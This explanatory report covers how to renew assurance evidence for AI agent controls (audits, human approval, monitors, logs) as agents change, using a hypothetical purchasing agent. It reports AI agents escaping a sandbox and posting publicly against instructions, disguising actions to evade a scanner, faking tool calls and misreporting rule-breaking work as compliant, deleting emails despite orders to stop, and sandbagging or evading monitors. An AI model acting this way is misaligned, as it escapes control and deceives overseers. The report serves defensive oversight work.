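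The economists Gans and Holden modelled this problem mathematically. An agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and decides how much effort to put into hiding an unauthorised action. A provider decides how often to audit, how large the penalties are and what the agent's training rewards. The agent knows the odds of an audit but, in the basic case, not whether one will take place.

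In simplified notation, let g be the agent's gain from a violation, c the cost of concealing it, d the chance that an audit still detects it, a the probability of an audit and S the penalty. The agent commits the violation if

g − c − a·d·S > 0

The provider can deter a violation by setting the audit probability, a, to at least (g − c)/(d·S) for every available way of concealing it. Here g is the agent's gain from the violation, c is the number of points it loses by concealing the violation, d is the chance that an audit detects the concealed violation, and S is the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 100 points and an audit always detects an open violation. The agent loses four points by concealing a violation, which cuts an audit's chance of detecting it to 20%. The table shows the best choice for an agent that gains five points from a violation and for one that gains ten.

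| Audit rate | Agent that gains 5 | Agent that gains 10 | Chance of catching a remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 4% |
| 10% | Complies | Violates and conceals it | 2% |
| Above 30% | Complies | Complies | None remain |

Raising the audit rate from 4% to 10% deters one kind of agent and leads the other to conceal its violations. If each kind has 500 opportunities, violations fall by half, from 1,000 to 500, but detected violations fall from 40 to 10. An assurer who saw only the detected violations would think the problem had shrunk by three quarters. Gans and Holden prove more generally that stronger auditing deters some violations and increases concealment of the rest, so the chance of catching a remaining violation can fall.

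Larger penalties can make up for rare audits, but only if some evidence survives. With a penalty of 1,000 points, auditing just over 3% of cases would deter both agents in the example. But if the second agent could give up four points to erase all the evidence, it would gain six points no matter how large the penalty or how frequent the audits. The provider would then have to make concealment harder or violations less rewarding.

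Rare audits also fail if the agent can find out in advance which cases the provider will audit. If the agent loses two points by finding out, the one that gains ten from a violation can still come out ahead on average by committing violations only when no audit is due. To prevent this, the provider must audit at least 80% of cases, whatever the penalty.

The reward for stopping also matters. Suppose a request has no permitted solution and an agent gets no reward for stopping. If the only penalty for cheating is losing the reward for finishing, the agent has nothing to lose by trying to cheat, as long as the attempt itself has no downside. Gans and Holden find that OpenAI's tests had this flaw. Evidence of the main violation survived the agents' efforts to alter it, but an agent could lose at most its credit for the task, and OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance. In the purchasing company,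 giving the agent as much credit for referring an impossible request as for completing an ordinary one would give it less reason to invent a solution.

The working paper is theoretical, has not been peer reviewed and reports no experiment on agents. It assumes an agent that understands the odds and weighs gains against penalties, and Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty may not change how an AI agent ranks its actions. The purchasing company has less power than the provider in the paper's model, because it rents its agent's language model and doesn't write the training objective. The company can still control the records, which cases to audit and what the agent gains by finishing.

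### Sampling live work

Examining live work is the most direct way to close the gap between test and live conditions. A random sample of last week's decisions has the real mix of tasks, tools and stakes, and the agent had no test to recognise. But the sample still contains few rare cases, and any bad orders in it have already gone out. An agent that knows the company reviews its work may also behave differently all the time, either by taking more care or by concealing more.

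Checking enough decisions by hand is expensive, so companies will be tempted to use AI reviewers. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models on agent logs that people had already labelled. When set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent logs, the best model caught nearly all cheating and about 80% of cases in which an agent had hidden its abilities.

Suppose such a reviewer catches 80% of violations, and 50 of the purchasing agent's 5,000 weekly decisions are violations. The reviewer will flag 40 of them, along with about 248 innocent decisions, so only one alert in seven will be genuine, and ten violations will escape. The company can still estimate how common violations are. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of decisions flagged, then divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

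(5.75% − 5%)/(80% − 5%) = 1%

Hall and Thompson likewise conclude that AI reviewers are useful for measuring how common misbehaviour is but unsuitable where catching nearly every case is very important. Even that measurement depends on knowing the reviewer's error rates on this kind of work. If the true false-alarm rate were 5.5%, the same calculation would give about 1.7% instead of 1%. People therefore need to check a sample of the decisions the reviewer passed as well as those it flagged.

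### Unannounced and more realistic tests

An assurer can also slip invented requests into the live queue. The conditions are then realistic, the right answers are known, and the assurer can include rare cases, such as a fraudulent supplier. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses the idea in theory. If an AI cannot tell whether a task is real, a badly motivated one may sometimes reveal itself in a test, or may behave well on real tasks in case they are tests.

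A related method uses honeytokens, pieces of false information that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as a password to an account that doesn't exist. Any attempt to use one raises an alarm. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models honeytokens as raising the perceived risk of detection, making the agent more cautious. In the model, that risk is known and fixed, so the model doesn't cover an agent that is unsure whether honeytokens exist, the case that matters most in practice.

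Both methods depend on the tests being indistinguishable from real work. If the invented suppliers all have addresses that appear in no other record, an agent with access to a business register could soon learn to spot them. The company also needs to intercept the resulting orders after the agent and any human approver have decided, so that neither sees a difference. It should change the invented cases often, particularly if the agent has a memory or shares notes with other agents.

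Making simulations more realistic is safer than testing in the live queue, but it has limits. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tried to reproduce the Hugging Face incident on an isolated network with 70 agents per run, compared with about 1,200 in the original. It could test only the first step, in which agents that can't finish a task ask for help on a channel that nobody assigned to them, because the next step depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure that an offline test can't reproduce. Realism can also add risk, and Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access during tests against its dangers. The purchasing agent needs a simpler setup. Replaying recent live requests in full, with their attachments, spelling mistakes and delays, would remove many of the differences listed in the table of conditions.

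### Records the agent cannot alter

All these remedies rely on records of what the agent did. If the agent can edit its own log, it may have removed evidence of violations from a log that looks clean. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that the independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident found faked tool calls in about 7% of transcripts. In the paper's own experiment, agents could not alter their logs, but 22% of their reports described rule-breaking code as compliant.

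The software framework around the model usually writes the log. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks in use and found that none kept any record beyond the one it wrote about itself. When AI examiners read these records, even the best missed half of the researchers' alterations. Comparing the record with a second one, written outside the framework, revealed both missing and invented entries. For the purchasing agent, the payment system's log can serve as the second record. An assurer should look for payments missing from the agent's log and for entries in it, such as a credit check, that the outside system never received.

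A second reviewer adds little if it relies on the same record. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) works through a constructed case much like the purchasing company's. In the weakest arrangement, a procurement agent reports on its own exceptions. In another, internal auditors use a second agent from the same model family to repeat the work from the provider's logs, which still earns the lowest grade for independence. A better arrangement uses an outside firm, another vendor's model, a fixed rule for matching invoices, and signed records of each tool call in a log that outsiders witness. These grades come from analysis, not an experiment. The second agent would presumably still catch some random slips, but few errors that both agents share and few events that the logs omit.

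Protected records, which the agent can't alter, don't always improve detection. In tests reported in *Truthgate* (2026), an AI judge with a complete protected record caught every cheat that arose naturally, and asking the agent what it had done worked just as well. But that question invited disclosure, and an agent may reveal less when it is writing for a reader it wants to please. A protected record helped when the agent could edit what the judge read, when it had removed evidence from its finished work, and when an event, such as an attempted network connection, was missing from the transcript. Two faults in the study's automatic scorer were discovered only after the run, so the tools that check the evidence also need testing.

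If the software sends a record's hash to an outside party as soon as it writes the record, any later edit can be detected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes this for messages between agents, human approvals and tool calls. The method protects only what the software captured before any tampering. It doesn't prevent violations, and an entry that was false when written will still have a valid hash.

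When several agents share a task, no single log records everything that happened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), published by Australia's industry department, warns that the reasoning behind a decision may be spread over many agents and handovers. It also warns that monitoring agents' messages may lead them to use hidden codes if the monitor's constraints conflict with their goals. For purchases, it would help to give each request a number that stays with it from the agent that writes it to the payment system, so that an assurer can at least match up the separate logs and see where one has a gap.

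## Testing the control against the agent that now runs

During an internal test in 2026, an OpenAI model spent about an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, an isolated environment that should have blocked outside access, and found one. It then posted its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only to an internal channel. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. A test of the sandbox with one of those models would have found no escape, and that result would have been accurate for that model. The restrictions failed because the new model was more persistent.

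A control's effectiveness therefore depends on what it constrains as well as on the control itself. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, makes a similar point about weak passwords, which undermine security even when the code has no flaw, because the weakness comes from the combination of the mechanism and the people who use it. Similarly, the failure rate that an assurer estimates from a sample describes the control and the agent together. Even if the purchasing company had left all its controls as they were in January, the new model could have made them less effective.

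A new model can also attempt fewer forbidden actions than the old one and still cause more harm, if it is better at getting past the control. The expected number of breaches a week is A × f, where A is the number of times a week that the agent attempts something the control should stop, and f is the chance that the control fails to stop an attempt. Suppose the January agent made ten attempts a week and the control missed 2% of them, which gives an average of one breach every five weeks. If the June agent makes only five attempts a week but succeeds in 8% of them, there will be one breach every two and a half weeks on average. A test in which the agent makes no attempts doesn't measure f, so the assurer has to provoke attempts, usually in a simulation.

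*Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* (Kale, 2026) says that organisations that use agents probably already have some controls, such as human approval, activity logs and access restrictions. The table covers these controls and automated monitors, and shows how evidence about each becomes outdated.

| Control | What it assumes about the agent | What makes an old result expire | Test that renews it |
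|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed technical limit | It has no other route to the action, and permitted steps stay harmless in combination | A new tool, account or connected agent; a more persistent model | Check the list of routes, then give the present agent tasks it could finish only by exceeding the limit |
| Human approval | Its proposals are few and clear enough for a person to judge | More proposals, growing habit, more persuasive requests | Plant bad proposals in the normal queue and count the rejections |
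| Automated monitor | Its misbehaviour resembles the examples used to build the monitor | A new model in the agent or the monitor; longer runs | Score the monitor on new runs of the present agent |
| Logs and later review | Its important actions appear in the log, and people can still undo them | Faster work, irreversible actions, systems outside the log | Stage an incident and time its discovery and reversal |

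### How far agents change between tests

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their capability by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, so a model may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

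Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon of leading models has doubled about every four months. At that rate, a test run m months ago used models with 2^(−m/4) of today's horizon. That fraction is 2^(−3), or an eighth, for a one-year-old test, and about 42% for the purchasing company's January test, which was five months old in June.

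These fractions are rough. METR warns that the task suite it used until autumn 2026 gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so the trend is least certain for the most capable models. In November it published results on a new suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

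Equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of METR's tasks also involve software. In a note on its measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A purchasing agent may therefore have improved much less than the headline trend implies, and none of these figures measures how well the agent can get around a control.

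The trend affects a company only when its agent gets a new model. If a company uses one dated model version for a year, the model's capability doesn't grow during that time. When the provider retires that version, the company gets the whole year's increase at once, and the control has to work on an agent that may be several times more capable than the one in the baseline test.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) analysed the risks of its model Claude Opus 4 and set conditions for applying the analysis to later models with similar capabilities and risks. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 met these conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. The purchasing company could have set similar conditions in January, for example that the result would no longer apply if a new model could complete much longer tasks.

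### Fixed technical limits

A fixed technical limit, such as a permission, spending cap or sandbox, is a rule in ordinary software that applies whatever text the model generates. An instruction to the agent is not a fixed limit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

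An agent that keeps trying can get past a limit that looked strong in a short test. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. An agent that gives up after ten attempts gets through about 1% of the time, and one that makes 1,000 attempts gets through about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent like this. No number of attempts will succeed if the limit has no gap, but an agent that learns from its failures may find an existing gap sooner than this calculation suggests. In either case, a ten-minute test provides little evidence about whether the limit will hold against an agent that works for ten hours.

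Permissions also tend to become looser as people use an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of its programming agent had created a standing rule that lets certain commands run without approval. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Each rule saves its user some interruptions, and few users are likely to think of it as changing a control that someone has tested.

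To renew the evidence, the assurer can log in with the agent's account and list what that account can reach, since the policy document may be out of date. The assurer then runs the current agent in a sealed simulation, for as long as it would run in live use, on tasks it cannot finish within its limits. An agent that stops and asks for help passes. If the agent looks for a way around a limit and the limit holds, the control has passed, but the assurer has also learned that the company now depends on that control.

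### Benchmarking the spending cap

An assurer might reply that a spending cap doesn't become less reliable as agents become more capable. The purchasing company's payment software blocks any order over $10,000, so it would block a $12,000 order however capable the agent was. On this view, the assurer can still benchmark the cap.

This is right about the comparison itself, because comparing two numbers leaves almost no room for the kind of unknown flaw that a persistent agent may find in complicated software such as a sandbox. But the audit committee wants to know whether the agent can commit the company to a large purchase without a person's approval. The old test shows only that the payment software blocks large single orders. That is enough if every route by which the agent can commit money passes through the cap.

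By June, the agent may have a route that nobody has listed. Suppose the new supplier database also lets its users accept quotations. Accepting one creates a contract, but the payment software has no record of it until the invoice arrives. The cap still works as it did in January, but the company already owes the money. Yan notes that agents can discover tools while they work, and that no central authority verifies whether a tool's name and description fully describe its effects. A list of routes can therefore become incomplete without the company deciding to change anything.

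Permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. If the agent signs up for a service at $900 a month for two years, every payment is far below the cap, but the company has committed itself to $21,600. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the agent may just have chosen the lowest monthly price. OpenAI observed the same pattern in its long-running model, where each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the overall result. Repeated tests of the cap on single orders can't reveal this problem.

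The company can make benchmarking safer by putting a limit at a point that every payment route passes through. For example, it could give the agent a separate bank account that only a person can refill, with $50,000 in it and no credit. Payments from that account then can't total more than $50,000 between refills, whatever model the agent uses. The assurer can benchmark this limit as long as the agent can't reach another account. But the limit restricts only what the agent can pay, so the company needs a separate rule about who may sign contracts.

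In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) commented on Anthropic's test results and likewise favoured running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Limiting access avoids having to judge each action, but it also makes the agent less useful. For example, a purchasing agent that can't buy anything can only give advice.

Some limits that look fixed rely on a model. Yan built a proxy, a program that stands between an agent and its tools and can block a call before it takes effect. The user's rules apply to consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, so a language model sorts the tools by consequence. The model's labels for what a tool does exactly matched the human labels for 69% of 100 tools it had not seen before, many of them deliberately difficult. An assurer could benchmark the code that applies the rules, but would need to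 retest the sorting whenever the tools or the model changed.

### Human approval

A person who approves an agent's actions can stop a bad one only by noticing it. Even in January, the assurer's test didn't show that approvers would notice and refuse a bad request. It found that a person had approved each of the 60 exceptions before the order went out, but someone who approved everything without reading it would have left the same 60 clean records.

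Anthropic measured the difference in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on a programming task with an agent that asked for permission before acting, and at some point the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, regardless of session length.

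The testers and the automated check together would have caught 943 commands, six more than the check alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. A company that adds a tired reviewer to an automated check may therefore gain less than it would expect from the success rate of each alone.

An assurer can't apply the 13.6% figure to a purchasing department. The testers had none of their own work at stake, which may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also sells the automated check and published the results when it announced that the check would become the default. The fall from 17% to 5% is more useful, because it suggests that testing approvers at nine in the morning can overstate how well they perform at four in the afternoon.

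In live use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. They may pay more attention to plans because plans are rarer and easier to understand, or they may just disagree with plans more often. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, since most requests are probably harmless.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the programming agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

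That may be right, but the study doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of the agent's turns run uninterrupted. Fewer interventions can also be a sign that the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

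*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains how the decline can continue unnoticed. Automation bias leads reviewers to stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, and they may eventually lose the skill to judge it. This can begin long before anything goes wrong, so the control weakens while its record still shows no failures.

One response is to send fewer cases to people. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that referring more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe, because every referral uses up attention. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten of the day's 200 exceptions are bad. If the company sends a reviewer only the 20 riskiest, which include six of the bad ones, and the reviewer catches 90% of those six, the reviewer stops five or six. If it sends all 200 and fatigue lowers the catch rate to 30%, the reviewer stops three. With a catch rate of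 60% on all 200, the results would be about even, so the company has to measure how its own reviewers' catch rate falls as volume rises.

Yan found that fewer approval requests don't guarantee better decisions. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on each action separately, and about 40% of the excessive actions went ahead. Others first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about certain kinds of action. They received about 11 requests instead of 18, but 60% of the excessive actions went ahead, mostly because participants had chosen "ask" and then approved the action. The session was too short to show much about long-term fatigue, but it shows that people can approve excessive actions even when they aren't overwhelmed.

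The information shown in an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the action had gone through automatically, for instance because the user had switched off the requests, and in 31 the request had shown a command without making its effect clear (some reports involved both). Similarly, a purchasing manager who sees "accept quotation 4471" can't tell from the request what it would commit the company to, whereas "commit $21,600 over two years to an unlisted supplier" states the effect.

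The agent may also respond to refusals differently from the one reviewers are used to. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent carried on with another approach. The user couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit they had tried to set. In January, a refusal ended the purchasing request. If the June agent instead submits a reworded version, the assurer should count how many refused requests are later approved in another form.

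The most direct way to renew evidence about approval is to plant bad requests in the normal queue and see whether people reject them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that planted cases, audits and staff rotation keep working even when a reviewer's judgement gets worse, because they don't depend on that judgement. If reviewers reject all 30 of 30 independent planted requests, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is about 9.5%. The assurer should spread the cases over the working day and keep them rare, since reviewers who expect a trap will read more carefully. The planted requests should also match the style of current ones. If another agent now writes fluent justifications for staff, a clumsy request from January will be too easy to reject.

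### Automated monitors

An automated monitor reads what an agent does, or what it writes while reasoning, and raises an alarm or blocks the action. Its developers build and test it on examples of misbehaviour. The test result becomes weaker evidence that the monitor works when the agent begins to misbehave in ways those examples don't cover.

This happened to OpenAI with the long-running model. Many of the company's safety controls examined one action at a time. In one case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions, and the model then disguised the attempt so that the scanner would not detect it. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session and alert the user.

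Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention. However, it published no detection rates, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. Because OpenAI already knew about these situations, the replays are good evidence that the monitor would catch similar failures but weaker evidence that it would catch new kinds. They also covered only internal use of this model, and agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests caused the Hugging Face incident in the same month.

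Monitors that read a model's written reasoning depend on that reasoning to reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which calls the decrease "substantial". When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

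OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise better behaved than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. A fall in flags is hard to interpret when monitoring has also become harder. If a monitor caught 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of another's, the second would receive half as many flags for the same amount of misbehaviour. Astra also respected limits better in OpenAI's separate alignment tests, so much of the improvement may be real. But an assurer shouldn't treat fewer flags after a model update as proof of better behaviour until someone has measured the monitor's detection rate on the new model.

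A monitor that ignores the agent's reasoning doesn't have this weakness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated monitor for its programming agent. The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent couldn't talk the monitor into a bad decision. The monitor can therefore still block a harmful action when the agent hides its reasons, but only if the action itself looks harmful.

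In an early test, this monitor missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. A monitor on the purchasing agent could make the same mistake by treating a manager's approval of one chair order as permission for the next. Anthropic does not recommend replacing careful human review with the monitor where the stakes are high.

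Improving a monitor can also introduce new misses. Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's monitor with invented cases of misbehaviour. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, Apollo tested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but a test showing that the old version caught a particular attack did not guarantee that the new version would catch it.

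An assurer can retest a monitor on new runs of the current agent, including some in which testers have told the agent to break a rule and hide it. The runs should be as long as live ones, and the monitor's developers shouldn't see them in advance. The agent may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, so the assurer should also include recent live runs in which people have found violations. Scoring single bad actions separately from harmful sequences of permitted actions helps, because a monitor can do well on single actions and badly on sequences.

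### Logs and later review

Logs and later review work only if the record contains the important events and reviewers discover a problem early enough to matter. OpenAI discovered the long-running model's public post too late. It closed the post quickly, but other participants in the public contest had already seen the technique, and several later record-breaking entries cited it. The disclosure did little harm in this case, but if the post had contained a customer list, a complete log would have helped the company understand the leak, not reverse it.

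Most agent actions are easier to undo. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that only 0.8% of agents' actions through the company's public programming interface appeared irreversible. But an AI model made that estimate, and nearly half of the actions were in software development, where people can often restore an earlier version. A purchasing company would have to work out its own figure, which would depend partly on how long its suppliers give it to cancel an order.

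Reviewing the log afterwards also becomes a weaker control when an agent gains authority. In January, a person could stop a bad recommendation before the next log review, but in June the purchasing agent approves small exceptions itself, and nobody checks them until the review. Suppose it approves 300 a week and an update makes it get one in ten wrong. With a weekly review, about 30 bad orders may go out before anyone notices, compared with about six if someone reviews the log every working day. The company would have to review more often to keep the control as strong as it was.

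A log can also become incomplete when the agent changes. The company may have connected the supplier database without arranging to log what the agent does there. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* adds that recording every model call and tool use can cost too much, and that the records may be spread across organisations that don't share them. Anthropic, a model provider, can't reliably link separate API requests into one session, so it may see each step a customer's agent takes without being able to reconstruct the sequence.

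Even a complete log needs interpretation. Dykstra points out that a log is evidence of the events it records, not of the intent or context behind them. An entry may show that the agent accepted a quotation, but not that it had seen a cheaper one or that a person had refused the same purchase an hour earlier.

Reviewers often use AI to find suspicious log entries, which people then examine. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic test such reviews with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions, and describes the published information about the reviews' effectiveness as insufficient. These tests show whether the reviewer recognises a violation in the log, but not whether a real violation would appear there or whether anyone would act on the alarm in time.

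Staging an incident tests all of this together. The assurer could arrange with a trusted supplier for the purchasing agent's account to place a harmless order that breaks company policy, without telling the people who review the log. The assurer then checks how long the reviewers take to notice the order, whether they can reconstruct what happened from the records alone, and whether they cancel the order before the supplier would have shipped it. If they find the order after three days and the supplier ships after two, the company can't rely on the review to stop such an order, though the review can still help it correct the agent.

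## Deciding which evidence to keep, retest or withdraw

By June, the assurer has a list of what has changed in the purchasing agent and a way to retest each control. If the assurer repeated every test after every change, the next change might arrive before they had finished. But most changes affect only some of the conclusions drawn from an old test, so the assurer can go through those conclusions one at a time.

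### From a change to a decision

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the claims that rest on the old evidence.
2. Under each claim, list the assumptions that connect it to the evidence.
3. Mark the assumptions that the change has made false or doubtful.
4. Keep the evidence if the change affects none of the claim's assumptions. Supplement it with new tests if an assumption has become doubtful. Withdraw it from the claim if a necessary assumption has become false.

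Listing the claims takes care because a short conclusion can contain several. "The control over purchasing exceptions works" might mean that every exception reaches a person, that no order goes out until that person approves it, and that the person would refuse a bad request. The 60 January records support the first two claims but never supported the third, so the assurer has no evidence to keep for it.

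A result that the assurer withdraws from one claim may still support others.

It is often unclear whether a change matters. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that sorts claims after a change into valid, invalid and uncertain, and marks both the invalid and the uncertain ones for new evidence. Anyone who wants to keep an old result then has to give a reason. Marking every claim as uncertain is also a mistake. The paper cites a survey which found that analyses of a change's impact tend to be too pessimistic, and that people mostly do them by hand, at high cost and with many errors. An assurer can avoid some of this pessimism by asking how the change could affect the claim. For example, a redesign of the approval screen that hides the supplier's name could affect it, but a new logo could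 not.

The framework also includes an advance estimate of the effort needed to renew each piece of evidence, so that people can weigh effort against safety when deciding what to renew first. The purchasing company can rerun its reference tasks overnight, but planting bad requests among real ones might take two weeks. If the planted requests test the more dangerous failure, the company shouldn't put them off just because they take longer.

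### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that divides a general claim into narrower ones and links each to its evidence and assumptions. It also records reasons for doubt, which engineers call defeaters. Part of the purchasing company's case might look like this:

- *General claim:* no large exception goes ahead without a person's approval.
- *Narrower claim:* every large exception reaches a person. *Evidence:* the January records. *Assumption:* the agent recognises exceptions as well as it did in January.
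- *Narrower claim:* no large order goes out before the person approves it. *Evidence:* the January records. *Assumption:* every order passes through the payment software.
- *Reason for doubt:* approvers may not read what they approve.

Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. When something changes, the assurer finds the assumptions that depend on it and follows the links up to the claims. Without a written case, only the people who ran the test may know these links, and they may have left.

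Software can do part of this work. Abeywickrama and colleagues built a tool that rewrites sections of an assurance case when the results of a mathematical analysis change, and demonstrated it on a scenario in which a robot measures radiation in a nuclear store. They built only the part of their framework that covers evidence from before deployment, and have designed but not built the parts that would update the case during operation and after a modification. The robot is also easier to analyse than a purchasing agent because its rules are mathematically precise. For example, it slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one. A purchasing agent may have to judge whether a supplier's excuse is convincing, and nobody has an equally precise rule for that.

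*Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (Britto, 2026) sets out a research agenda for automatically identifying which claims each software change affects, which evidence can be reused and what needs replacing. Britto describes the architecture as a hypothesis, but his warning that evidence from models in the same family may share errors is already useful when a model changes. If the purchasing company checks its agent with an AI reviewer that runs on the same model, a single update changes both. The assurance case should therefore link the model to the reviewer's results as well as the agent's.

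An out-of-date assurance case can do harm by making old evidence look current. Dykstra recommends that organisations track their assumptions and invalidate evidence when an assumption fails, and proposes "invalidation latency" as one measure of whether they do. For the purchasing company, this would be the time between a change and the day people stop relying on the evidence it affects. Suppose the company began letting the agent approve small exceptions on 2 March, and the assurer withdrew the January result from that claim on 15 June. The latency would be 15 weeks. At 300 small exceptions a week, the agent would have made about 4,500 approvals in that time while the company relied on evidence about a different control.

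### The purchasing agent's three changes

The table applies the procedure to the changes since January. The supplier database appears twice because it affects two claims in different ways.

| Change | Claim it affects | Decision on the January result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | Every large exception reaches a person | Supplement | The new model may treat as routine some requests that the old one recognised as exceptions |
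| Supplier database, used to look up suppliers | Every large exception reaches a person | Supplement | The database may call a supplier "approved" that is not on the company's own list |
| Supplier database, used to accept quotations | No large order goes out before a person approves it | Keep, once the company has switched this function off | The agent could bypass the payment software, but without the function the old assumption holds again |
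| Power to approve small exceptions | A person approves every small exception | Withdraw | People no longer do this, and none of the 60 cases includes a decision by the agent |

One new sample can serve both decisions to supplement the evidence, since the June agent has both the new model and the database. The sample must include requests that the agent treated as routine, because any exceptions it missed will be among them. If the assurer finds missed exceptions, running the same requests without the database would help show whether the database or the model is responsible.

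Restoring an assumption, for example by switching off the quotation function, can take less work than replacing evidence. The assurer still has to confirm, using the agent's own account, that the function no longer works.

Changes can also interact. In January, if the agent mistook an unlisted supplier for a listed one, it made a bad recommendation, but in June the same mistake can produce an order. An assurer who considered the model update and the new power separately might call each a modest risk and miss that the new power has made the model's mistakes more expensive. After reviewing the changes one by one, it is therefore worth checking the claims again with all the changes in place.

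### Valid evidence that doesn't apply

Shajari distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that is applicable, and lets a piece of evidence count only if it is both:

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Here e is the evidence, t is the time, and Xₜ is the state of the agent and its surroundings at t. If the assurer discovers that someone backdated approvals in the January records, the January result is invalid. If the records are genuine, the result is valid but doesn't apply to decisions the agent makes itself.

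Unlike forged records, a test result that no longer applies can become good evidence again if the old conditions return. For example, if the June model performs badly and the company goes back to the January version, the assurer can reuse that version's test results, provided that the other assumptions still hold.

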